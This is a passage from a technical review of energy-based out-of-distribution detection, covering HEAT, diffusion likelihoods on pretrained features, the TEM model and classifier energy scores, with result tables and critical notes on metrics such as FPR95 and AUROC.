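Elflein's thesis reports essentially the same main results and reaches the same conclusions, but it is not an independent replication. It describes the training differently, with 30 sampling steps for images instead of 100, and 100 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 50. The scores are the same in both documents, so at least one of these descriptions must be wrong.

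## Energy models built on learned features instead of pixels

Elflein and colleagues' energy models improved most on natural outliers when they were fitted to a classifier's features instead of pixels. Several later detectors also use learned features. They score an image x by E(φ(x)), where the encoder φ is a network already trained for another purpose, with its weights held fixed. Two images with the same features get the same energy even if their pixels differ, so the detector can't use any difference that φ discards. Such a detector may work well because of the energy model, the features or both.

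### Correcting a simple density

Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from a simple density estimate and trained an energy model only to correct its errors. Their method, HEAT, uses the features that a frozen classifier computes just before its logits, which are 512 numbers per image for their CIFAR networks and 2,048 for ImageNet. The energy of a feature vector z is

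E_h(z) = E_q(z) + E_θ(z),

where E_q is the energy of the simple estimate q and E_θ is a six-layer network. In terms of density, the correction multiplies q by exp(-E_θ). A correction of -1 therefore makes the density 2.7 times as high, before renormalisation.

They corrected three simple estimates separately:

- A Gaussian mixture has one Gaussian per class, centred on the class mean μ_c, with a covariance S shared by all classes. Its energy is -log Σ_c exp(-½(z - μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(z - μ_c)).
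- A second mixture has the same form, but describes how much each feature varies across the image instead of its average.
- The classifier energy score comes from the logits. It is not the energy of a proper density, because it keeps falling as the logits grow, but a sampler needs only its gradient.

Training follows the maximum likelihood recipe of Du and Mordatch. Since q is fixed, its energy drops out of the gradient, and the loss is

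⟨E_θ(z)⟩_data - ⟨E_θ(z)⟩_hybrid.

The negative samples come from the hybrid model. They start as draws from q and go through 20 Langevin steps. Training raises the energy where q puts too much density, because negative samples outnumber real features there, and lowers it where q puts too little.

The noise in these steps is two to six times weaker than the sampling formula requires, a much smaller gap than in Du and Mordatch's sampler. But the steps are so short that the noise moves each coordinate by only about 0.01 over all 20. Unless the energy is steep, the negative samples therefore stay close to the original draws from q, and the correction must mainly learn how real features differ from those draws.

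Some of those differences are useless for detection. The classifier's features are averages of non-negative values, while samples from a Gaussian can have negative entries. The network can reduce its loss by giving high energy to vectors with negative entries, but an outlier's features never have any because they come from the same classifier. This may be one reason the gains from the correction were modest.

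Lafon and colleagues also added a penalty, λ times the average of E_θ², with λ = 10. It resembles Du and Mordatch's penalty, but here it is meant to keep the hybrid close to q. On CIFAR-10, values of λ from about 2 to 50 gave better detection than the Gaussian mixture alone. With much smaller values, the network overrode the mixture and detection was poor, while a value of 100 left the mixture almost unchanged.

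Negative samples can also start from altered training examples. In *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023) compress each example with an autoencoder, add noise to the compressed code and decode it again. In images, this changes colours or shapes rather than adding speckles. Langevin sampling then lowers the altered copy's energy, with a term that keeps it near its starting point, to produce the negative sample. They reason that no sampler can cover a high-dimensional space and that outliers partly resembling the data are the most useful for training. They applied the method to images, sound and feature vectors.

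### Combining several estimates

HEAT combines the K = 3 corrected energies with

E(z) = (1/β) log Σₖ exp(β Eₖ(z)).

Before combining the energies, Lafon and colleagues subtract each one's training mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that no single estimate dominates. As β approaches zero, the formula ranks inputs by their average energy. It approaches the maximum energy when β is large and positive, and the minimum when β is large and negative. For example, an input with energies 4, 0 and 0 looks more unusual than one with 1, 1 and 1 by the average or the maximum, but less unusual by the minimum. The main results use the average.

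The table gives averages over six sets of outliers: the other CIFAR set, a reduced version of ImageNet, two sets of scenes, Textures and SVHN. For each training set, all scores use the same classifier.

| Score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 35.1% | 0.933 | 66.2% | 0.813 |
| Gaussian mixture, corrected | 31.5% | 0.938 | 64.9% | 0.821 |
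| Mixture on feature variation | 32.7% | 0.927 | 70.0% | 0.796 |
| Mixture on feature variation, corrected | 30.7% | 0.932 | 68.5% | 0.806 |
| Classifier energy score | 32.6% | 0.918 | 74.3% | 0.790 |
| Classifier energy score, corrected | 31.0% | 0.925 | 72.6% | 0.796 |
| All three corrected scores | 23.5% | 0.948 | 63.9% | 0.830 |

The correction helped in all six comparisons but never raised the average AUROC by more than 0.01. On CIFAR-10, combining the scores helped more, lowering the FPR95 from 30.7% for the best single score to 23.5%. Pairing the classifier energy score with the mixture on feature variation produced most of this drop, reaching 23.6% without the third estimate. Lafon and colleagues did not combine the three uncorrected scores, so it is unclear how much the final result depends on the learned energy.

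On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, HEAT had an average AUROC of 0.926 and an FPR95 of 34.4% across iNaturalist (photographs of plants), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures, compared with 0.870 and 57.7% for the classifier energy score alone. HEAT's FPR95 was 5.9% on Textures but 58.8% on Places. Its average FPR95 fell from 34.4% to 25.5% with a ResNet-50 trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls features of the same class together.

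### An energy model without the Gaussian

One ablation by Lafon and colleagues comes close to isolating the energy model's effect. They trained an energy model from scratch on the same features, without a simple density as its base, and compared it with the Gaussian mixture and the corrected mixture. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-100.

| Outliers | Gaussian mixture | Energy model alone | Corrected mixture |
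|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 0.770 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| LSUN | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.748 |
| Places | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.759 |
| Textures | 0.924 | 0.845 | 0.922 |
| SVHN | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.967 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.821 |

The energy model did slightly better than the mixture on outliers that resemble the training data and clearly worse on Textures and SVHN. A Gaussian's energy grows with the square of the distance from the class means, so distant features always get high energy, whereas a freely trained network can assign them low energy in regions that its negative samples did not cover. On CIFAR-10, the mixture and the energy model tied at 0.933.

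The energy model also needed more data. When the researchers cut the CIFAR-100 training set to a tenth of its size, the energy model's AUROC fell by 12 points, while the mixture's fell by 0.3. With the features held fixed, replacing a Gaussian with a neural energy function brought no overall gain, and the neural function helped only as a small addition to the Gaussian.

### Likelihood on the features of pretrained encoders

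If learned features explain most of the improvement, they should also make ordinary density models work for out-of-distribution detection, including the kind that assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested this with a diffusion model in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*.

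A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data at many noise levels, which amounts to learning the gradient of the log-density at each level. These gradients define a smooth path that carries a feature vector z from time 0 to time 1, where it looks like Gaussian noise. If v is the velocity along the path, the log-density of the original vector is

log p(z) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt.

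This is a continuous version of the formula for flows, with the integral replacing the volume term. Because feature vectors are much smaller than images, the diffusion model can be a plain network that trains in about 12 minutes on one GPU.

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, as Glow had. When it was trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier instead, CIFAR-10 had the higher likelihood.

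The main tests used ImageNet as the in-distribution data and four sets of outliers: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs without ImageNet's classes) and ImageNet-O (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers). Ding and colleagues compared the likelihood with two simpler scores on the same features. One is the distance to the nearest training examples. The other, the residual, measures how far a vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. The table gives average AUROCs for seven encoders.

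| Encoder | Trained with labels | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | No | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| Vision Transformer | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| Swin | Yes | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| BiT | Yes | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |

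The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. Results for likelihood ranged from 0.638 to 0.952 across the encoders, while the three scores never differed by more than 0.07 on the same encoder. Likelihood was the best score on the Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and narrowly the best on DINOv2, but it was the worst on the other five encoders. Ding and colleagues suggest that the features of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50d and BiT are harder to model because they have more dimensions and a lopsided distribution.

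A test on medical images showed the same pattern. The in-distribution data were tissue samples without tumours, and the outliers were samples with tumours. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 on features from an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood "is not inherently flawed" and blame the properties of pixel space. They have good evidence for the second claim. They also found that diffusion models that fit DINOv2 features better were better at detecting outliers, which suggests that density measures something relevant, at least in that feature space.

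But moving from pixels to features does not by itself make likelihood a reliable detector. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, and on its features, iNaturalist outliers tended to receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution images (AUROC 0.414). Nearest neighbours and the residual also fell below 0.5, so the problem lay in the features rather than in likelihood specifically. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that density can detect outliers only in suitable coordinates. An encoder changes the coordinates and discards some information, and whether the resulting features suit a given set of outliers has to be tested.

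Good encoders also use knowledge learned from data outside the in-distribution set. The Vision Transformer was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about twenty times as many categories as the in-distribution set, and DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. Both may already have learned to distinguish the kinds of images used as outliers here. Glow and the model by Du and Mordatch were trained only on CIFAR-10.

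### TEM: contrastive training in a latent space

HEAT and the diffusion likelihood keep the encoder fixed and model its output. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) instead trained a large energy model, the Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM), that learns its own features with some help. TEM generates 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images with an FID of 3.82, much better than earlier energy models trained on their own negative samples.

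TEM operates on latent codes instead of pixels. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces these codes by compressing each picture from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Unlike the features in the previous experiments, the codes come from a network trained to reconstruct images, not to recognise what they show. Sampling them takes less computation than sampling pixels, but there is no particular reason to expect them to separate a plant from a dog.

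Lee and colleagues keep the core of Du and Mordatch's training but apply the loss to latent codes instead of pixels. Each negative sample starts from a replay buffer 99% of the time and from noise otherwise, then goes through 40 Langevin steps. The noise in each step is again too weak, this time by a factor of about 630. The training also includes the extra sampler loss that Du and colleagues introduced in 2021.

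The model also computes an energy at three depths of the network and adds them up. This multiplies the corresponding densities, so an image has a high density only if all three energies are low. Sampling from one energy at a time showed that they specialise to some degree, with the early one producing local texture, the middle one the layout of objects and the last one only the coarse content. Using all three energies gave better images than using one or two.

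The second is to align TEM's internal features with those of DINOv2. For each patch of a real image, an extra loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the two networks' features, after a small learned projection. This loss is never applied to negative samples, because they often look unlike any natural image and DINOv2's features for them mean little. Aligning them would also pull them towards the data while the main loss pushes them away. In a smaller version of TEM, aligning only real images lowered the FID from 42.8 to 19.9, while aligning negative samples as well gave an FID of 36.6.

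### TEM's outlier test

During training, Lee and colleagues hid the class label 15% of the time, so the model also learned an energy that does not depend on a label. They used this energy as the outlier score. After the autoencoder encodes an image, computing the score takes one forward pass through TEM. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as in-distribution data.

The baselines were DiT and SiT, two transformers that generate images by removing noise. Neither provides an energy directly, so the researchers added noise to each latent code, used the network to predict the noise (or, for SiT, a closely related velocity), and took the squared error as the score. A larger error should indicate an outlier. SiT+REPA is a version of SiT aligned with DINOv2 during training. The table gives AUROCs.

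| Model | iNaturalist | SUN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEM | 0.904 | 0.640 | 0.636 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
| DiT | 0.777 | 0.505 | 0.669 | 0.439 | 0.598 |
| SiT | 0.733 | 0.513 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.573 |
| SiT+REPA | 0.780 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.438 | 0.549 |

TEM has the highest average, and DiT beats it only on Places365. On Textures, all three diffusion-type models rank in the wrong direction, meaning they tend to denoise photographs of surfaces more accurately than ImageNet photographs. TEM ranks in the right direction on every set, but only by a modest margin on the two scene sets.

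The baselines are weak, however. They use a model's error at a single noise level, which is only one part of its likelihood, and other noise levels might give different results. Lee and colleagues did not compute the likelihoods of DiT or SiT along the path from data to noise, as Ding and colleagues did for features. The table therefore compares one energy model with a quick substitute for the diffusion models' densities, and does not show that energy models generally detect outliers better than diffusion models.

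SiT+REPA tests whether TEM's advantage comes from DINOv2. Alignment did not improve SiT's average, which fell from 0.573 to 0.549, and Lee and colleagues conclude that alignment alone does not explain the gap.

The control shows that alignment does not help a denoising error, but alignment could still help an energy. Predicting noise depends heavily on fine local detail, so a network could learn more about content without its denoising error reflecting it. TEM's energy heads, by contrast, take the aligned network's features directly as input. Comparing TEM's AUROCs with and without alignment would settle this. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model both ways for the image-quality comparison, but reported no outlier-detection results for either version.

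In experiments by Ding and colleagues, the distance to the nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features scored 0.991 on iNaturalist and 0.917 on Textures, compared with 0.904 and 0.687 for TEM. The comparison is rough because the protocols differ in detail, but DINOv2, which guided TEM's training, appears to contain far more information about outliers than TEM's energy uses.

### Separating the energy from the features

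HEAT, the diffusion likelihood and TEM all score a learned representation and use labels, additional images or both. None was designed to isolate the benefit of an energy function. The fairest evidence comes from comparing different scores on the same features, as in HEAT's comparison with a Gaussian mixture.

HEAT and the diffusion likelihood were tested on the same Vision Transformer and the same four sets of outliers. HEAT had an average AUROC of 0.965 and an FPR95 of 16.4%. A version of the diffusion model that also receives the classifier's predicted class had 0.964 and 17.1%, and the Gaussian distance to the nearest class mean had 0.960 and 19.5%. The energy model is ahead, but the Gaussian distance, which dates from the 1930s, does nearly as well when the features are this good.

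Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* that the choice of score matters less as encoders grow. They fitted a single Gaussian, without using labels, to the features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Its energy, ½(z - μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z - μ), is one of the simplest energy functions. They also tested a diffusion-based score, which compares the log-density's curvature with the squared length of its gradient. On near-OOD images for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the average AUROCs were as follows.

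| DINOv3 encoder | Single Gaussian | Diffusion-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

Replacing the small encoder with the large one raised both scores by at least 0.18 and narrowed the gap between them from 0.093 to 0.005. The single Gaussian on the large encoder separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.983 and from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.970. Results were similar for text, where the two scores reached 0.903 and 0.900 at detecting requests outside a known set of topics, using features from the language model Qwen3-4B.

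Even a strong encoder misses some kinds of outliers, and these kinds differ between encoders. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, trained separate diffusion models on the CIFAR-10 features of three encoders. The outliers included CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 images damaged by blur, noise and similar corruptions.

| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
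|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 is the best of the three for detecting new classes but very poor for detecting damaged images, because its training made its features insensitive to such damage. No energy function fitted to those features could recover the information the encoder has discarded. This insensitivity may be desirable in a system that should still recognise a blurred truck as a truck, but not in one that should raise an alarm when a camera fails.

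Bhuyan therefore combined the encoders. The method converts each diffusion model's likelihood into a p-value, which is the share of in-distribution images with a likelihood at least as low. The smallest p-value is the final score. This resembles HEAT's formula with a large positive β, where one high energy is enough to flag an input. The combination had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on SVHN, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10C and Textures.

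Bhuyan also proved that, at any given threshold, using the smallest p-value flags at least as many outliers as using the best single encoder. But it also flags more in-distribution images. If three independent tests each reject 5% of normal inputs, together they reject about 14%. Keeping the total at 5% requires a threshold of about 1.7% for each test, which misses some outliers that only one encoder detects.

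## The energy score of an ordinary trained classifier

Trained energy models need their own training run, even when they only score the features of an existing network. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) avoided that run by computing an energy from the logits of ordinary image classifiers that had no generative training. They used the formula from which Grathwohl and colleagues had built JEM.

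Their version includes a temperature T, which divides the logits:

E(x) = -T log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T).

At T = 1, this is the classifier energy score defined at the start. The detector accepts an input if -E(x) > τ and flags it otherwise.

As with other detectors, a developer sets τ using only in-distribution data, for example so that the detector flags the 500 highest energies among 10,000 held-out images. The method doesn't change the classifier's weights, so its accuracy stays the same, and the score uses only logits that the classifier already computes.

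### What softmax throws away

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability. If f_max is the largest logit and T = 1, its logarithm is

log max p(y|x) = f_max - log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) = E(x) + f_max.

Liu and colleagues argue that this sum loses useful information. In-distribution images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit than outliers, so adding the two cancels part of the difference.

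Softmax cancels the overall level of the logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another image 5, -3 and -4. The second set is the first with 5 subtracted from each logit, so softmax turns both into the same probabilities, with 0.9995 for the top class. The energies are about -10.0 and -5.0. A softmax detector therefore cannot distinguish the two images, while an energy detector rates the second as more unusual.

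Liu and colleagues compare an image from CIFAR-10 with one from SVHN. The classifier's confidence is 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, and their energies are -11.19 and -7.11. By the identity above, the top logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so the difference between them accounts for almost all of the difference in energy.

The pair is limited evidence, because confidence also ranks the house number as less normal, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on rankings. Whether a gap of 4.08 in energy is more useful than a gap of 0.01 in probability depends on how widely CIFAR-10 images spread on each scale. The same caution applies to the paper's histograms, where softmax scores cluster near 1 and energies form smooth curves. Stretching the top of the probability scale would also spread out the softmax scores, without changing any ranking.

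The level of the logits could also be noise, because the ordinary classification loss does not control it directly. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes a method that limits shifts in this level during training. Liu and colleagues say their energy aligns with the density of the inputs, but they did not train the classifier to fit a density, so the score has to be judged by how well it detects outliers.

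### The other logits count in opposite directions

Energy and softmax also differ in how they use the logits below the top one. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, wrote the two scores out to show this. In the notation used here,

exp(-E(x)) = exp(f_max) + Σ_others exp(fₖ),

1 / max p(y|x) = 1 + Σ_others exp(fₖ - f_max).

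Raising a logit other than the largest lowers both the energy and the maximum softmax probability, so the input looks more normal by its energy but less normal by that probability.

For example, a blurry photograph that could be a cat or a dog might have logits of 7 for both classes and negligible ones elsewhere, giving it a confidence of 0.5 and an energy of -7.7. A house number with a single logit of 7 has a confidence of almost 1 and an energy of -7.0. The house number is the outlier here, so energy ranks the pair correctly and softmax confidence does not. The reverse would be true if the blurry photograph were the outlier.

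Which direction works better depends on the network. Shijo and colleagues compared scores by FPR95 on three ImageNet classifiers and found that energy was best for one, softmax for another, and the largest logit alone for the third. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP, which matches images with text, gave in-distribution images a higher top logit than outliers and lower logits for the remaining classes. For a network like that, energy uses the top logit in the right direction but the others in the wrong one.

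### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Liu and colleagues tested two Wide ResNets, one trained on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.16% and one trained on CIFAR-100 with a test error of 24.04%. The outliers came from Textures, SVHN and four sets of scenes (Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN). Each cell gives the result for the maximum softmax probability, then for energy.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
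|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 0.885 → 0.852 | 83.29 → 79.41 | 0.733 → 0.763 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 0.919 → 0.910 | 84.59 → 85.82 | 0.714 → 0.740 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 0.882 → 0.899 | 82.84 → 80.56 | 0.738 → 0.754 |
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 0.898 → 0.926 | 82.80 → 81.04 | 0.755 → 0.789 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 → 8.26 | 0.957 → 0.984 | 66.54 → 35.32 | 0.838 → 0.935 |
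| LSUN, resized | 52.15 → 27.58 | 0.914 → 0.942 | 82.42 → 79.47 | 0.754 → 0.792 |
| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 0.909 → 0.919 | 80.41 → 73.60 | 0.755 → 0.796 |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered the FPR95 for all six outlier sets, by an average of 18 percentage points. The detector still accepted a third of the outliers, and average AUROC rose by only 0.01.

On CIFAR-100, most of the average improvement in FPR95 comes from the cropped LSUN images. Without them, the average falls only from 83.2% to 81.3%, so about four in five outliers are still classified as in-distribution. AUROC improves on every set, but by far the most on cropped LSUN.

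A third classifier, trained on SVHN, gave the most consistent gains. The energy score was better than softmax on all six outlier sets by both measures, and the average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.982. The energy score therefore ranks CIFAR-10 and SVHN images mostly correctly whichever of the two datasets the classifier was trained on, while flows do so only when trained on SVHN.

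Liu and colleagues also compared energy with two stronger detectors. ODIN slightly alters the image, then computes the softmax confidence at a high temperature. Its average FPR95 was 35.71% on CIFAR-10 and 74.64% on CIFAR-100, close to energy's on both. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much those features normally vary. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 37.08%, slightly worse than energy's, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.933. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 54.04%, clearly better than energy's 73.60%.

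The Mahalanobis result is just as uneven, however. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, this detector accepted 21% of the resized LSUN images and 91% of the cropped ones, while energy accepted 79% and 35%, respectively. Both versions show the same kind of scene, so the way the images are prepared can determine which detector performs better. Energy is also simpler to use, since it needs no feature statistics from the training images and has no settings to tune if T stays at 1.

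### How far the numbers can be trusted

The results in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) are averages over ten random batches of test images, but they come from only one trained classifier per in-distribution dataset. The tables give no standard deviations, which one referee had asked for in the reviews NeurIPS published.

The random seed used in training can affect the energy score's results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracies all lay between 74.2% and 74.5%, but on one set of scenes the energy score had an FPR95 of 53.3% with one copy and 57.9% with another. If the CIFAR classifiers vary by a similar amount, the 18-point gain on CIFAR-10 is too large to be due to the seed, but the 1.2-point loss on SVHN for CIFAR-100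 could easily be chance.

*A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports almost the same figures for CIFAR-10. On SVHN, for example, the FPR95 falls from 48.98% to 35.49% and the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.912. The figures match so closely that both papers probably used the same trained network. If so, the agreement confirms the calculation but is not a replication.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that averages results over several trained networks, gives less reason to expect a higher AUROC from energy than from softmax. For CIFAR-10, it reports AUROCs of 0.907 for softmax and 0.912 for energy on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, which Liu and colleagues left out of their main tests, softmax was slightly higher, at 0.880 against 0.876.

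### Why FPR95 can improve while AUROC gets worse

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, energy has a better FPR95 than softmax on SVHN and Textures but a worse AUROC. To see how this can happen, let a(r) be the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts a share r of in-distribution images. Then

FPR95 = a(0.95), and AUROC = 1 - ∫₀¹ a(r) dr.

In this form, AUROC is one minus the share of outliers accepted, averaged over all thresholds. On SVHN, the energy score accepts fewer outliers than softmax at r = 0.95 (35.6% against 48.5%) but slightly more on average (9.0% against 8.1%), so it must accept more at some other thresholds.

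A small example shows the pattern. Suppose there are 20 in-distribution images and 10 outliers:

- With softmax, 16 of the images rank ahead of every outlier and the other 4 rank behind 6 outliers. Accepting 19 images means accepting 6 outliers, so the FPR95 is 60%. The AUROC is 1 - (4/20 × 6/10) = 0.88.
- With energy, only 10 images rank ahead of every outlier, but the other 10 rank behind just 3 outliers. The FPR95 is 30% and the AUROC is 1 - (10/20 × 3/10) = 0.85.

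Energy does better than softmax at a loose threshold but worse at a strict one. On Textures, the published figures prove that energy does worse at some thresholds that accept less than 95% of in-distribution images. Its AUROC is 0.033 lower than softmax's, and looser thresholds can account for at most 0.05 × (1 - 0.593) = 0.020 of that difference, because they make up only a twentieth of the range and softmax accepts at least 59.3% of outliers there.

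Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that papers differ on which class counts as positive, so measures with the same name, such as FPR95, are different quantities. OpenOOD v1.5 treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that a detector rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of outliers.

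*Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) follows the OpenOOD set-up and appears to use this definition. For three CIFAR-10 classifiers, it reports an average FPR95 of 25.8% for softmax and 35.1% for energy on SVHN, and 35.0% and 51.8% on Textures. Energy therefore does worse than softmax on both outlier sets under this definition, although it does better on them under the other. For these outliers, energy would be the better choice for a system that can reject only 5% of normal inputs, but softmax would be better if the system must catch nearly all the outliers.

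Energy probably does better at loose thresholds because it does not penalise an image for resembling two known classes. Softmax gives low confidence to difficult in-distribution images, such as a photograph that could be a cat or a dog, so accepting 95% of in-distribution images requires a loose threshold that also accepts many outliers.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compares energy with softmax scores on a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants from iNaturalist as the outliers. Energy detected outliers better overall, but was no better at separating them from correctly classified images. The gain came from misclassified images, whose scores were closer to those of correctly classified images under energy than under softmax. This is a disadvantage if the detector is also supposed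 to catch the classifier's mistakes, because it should then reject misclassified images along with the outliers.

### The comparison with generative models

Liu and colleagues also compared their CIFAR-10 result with those of models trained to represent density, and concluded that energy outperforms them. The table gives AUROCs. The first row is from Liu and colleagues, and the rest are from Grathwohl and colleagues, including three density rows for Glow and the two energy models.

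| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, maximum softmax probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Du and Mordatch, density | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Du and Mordatch, maximum softmax probability | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Class-conditional Glow, density | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Class-conditional Glow, maximum softmax probability | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

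For Du and Mordatch's model, the paper lists 0.43, 0.54 and 0.69 without labeling them as softmax scores, so a reader would assume they measure how well its energy performs. The figures for Glow are also softmax scores, and on SVHN they make it look far better than its density does. When the density rows are used instead, the ordinary classifier's energy outperforms both models on all three outlier sets.

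The gap between 0.91 and 0.67 on SVHN is striking because JEM's log-density is the same function of the logits as the energy score, apart from the sign and the constant log Z. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the energy worked so much better in one paper than in the other. Liu and colleagues point to the difficulty of training generative models, which a classifier avoids. This is plausible because JEM's training often diverged, but the two networks also differed in other ways. For example, JEM did not use batch normalisation, and it misclassified 7.1% of test images, compared with 5.16% for the ordinary classifier.

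The comparison is mainly between the outputs of good classifiers, whether scored by energy or softmax, and densities that fit the data poorly. It does not show that energy is a better score than softmax. JEM's softmax score performs almost identically to the classifier's energy score on all three sets, and slightly better on faces. For Liu and colleagues' classifier, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.919 on SVHN, slightly higher than that of the energy score.

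Not every classifier gives a useful energy score, either. The score from Elflein and colleagues' much smaller Wide ResNet, also trained on CIFAR-10, was slightly worse than guessing at detecting SVHN images.

### The choice of temperature

ODIN showed that a high temperature helps softmax detect outliers. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for energy. When they varied T from 1 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 rose with the temperature, so they recommend T = 1. They attribute the rise to high temperatures making the predictions more uniform and the energies harder to tell apart.

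An approximation makes the reason clearer. When T is much larger than the logits,

E(x) ≈ -T log K - f̄,

where K is the number of classes and f̄ is the average logit. The first term is the same for every input, so energy ends up ranking inputs by their average logit. Liang and colleagues observed that in-distribution images and outliers often have similar average logits and differ mainly in how far the top one stands out. Logits of 10, 2 and 1, for example, have the same average as 5, 4 and 4. At T = 1 their energies are -10.0 and -5.6. At T = 1,000 both are about -1,103 and differ by only 0.008, which small variations in the average logit from image to image would swamp.

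The maximum softmax probability behaves differently at high temperature. It becomes approximately

(1/K) × [1 + (f_max - f̄)/T],

which ranks inputs by the gap between the top logit and the average. This is the feature that Liang and colleagues found to be informative, and their own detector uses it directly. The same temperature therefore removes the useful part of the energy score and keeps the useful part of the softmax score.

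The original test did not include temperatures below 1. As T approaches 0, the energy approaches -f_max, the negative of the top logit. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) covers this range on a dataset of user requests and finds that values between 0.5 and 1 work relatively well. A high temperature may still help after a different kind of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses one to widen the energy gap in a network whose training included outliers. For an ordinary classifier, T = 1 is a sensible default, and choosing it requires no outlier examples.

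## Why a classifier's energy rises on unfamiliar inputs, and when it does not

An ordinary classifier learns to tell classes apart, not to model how common an image is, so it is not obvious why its energy should be higher for outliers. Liu and colleagues describe the score as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". They base their argument on how the classification loss changes the logits.

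For an image x with label y, the loss is

L = -log p(y|x) = -f_y(x) - E(x).

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is p(y|x) - 1 with respect to the true class's logit and p(k|x) with respect to the logit of every other class k. A training step therefore raises the true class's logit and lowers the others. The true class's term usually dominates the sum inside E(x), so Liu and colleagues conclude that training lowers the energy of in-distribution images.

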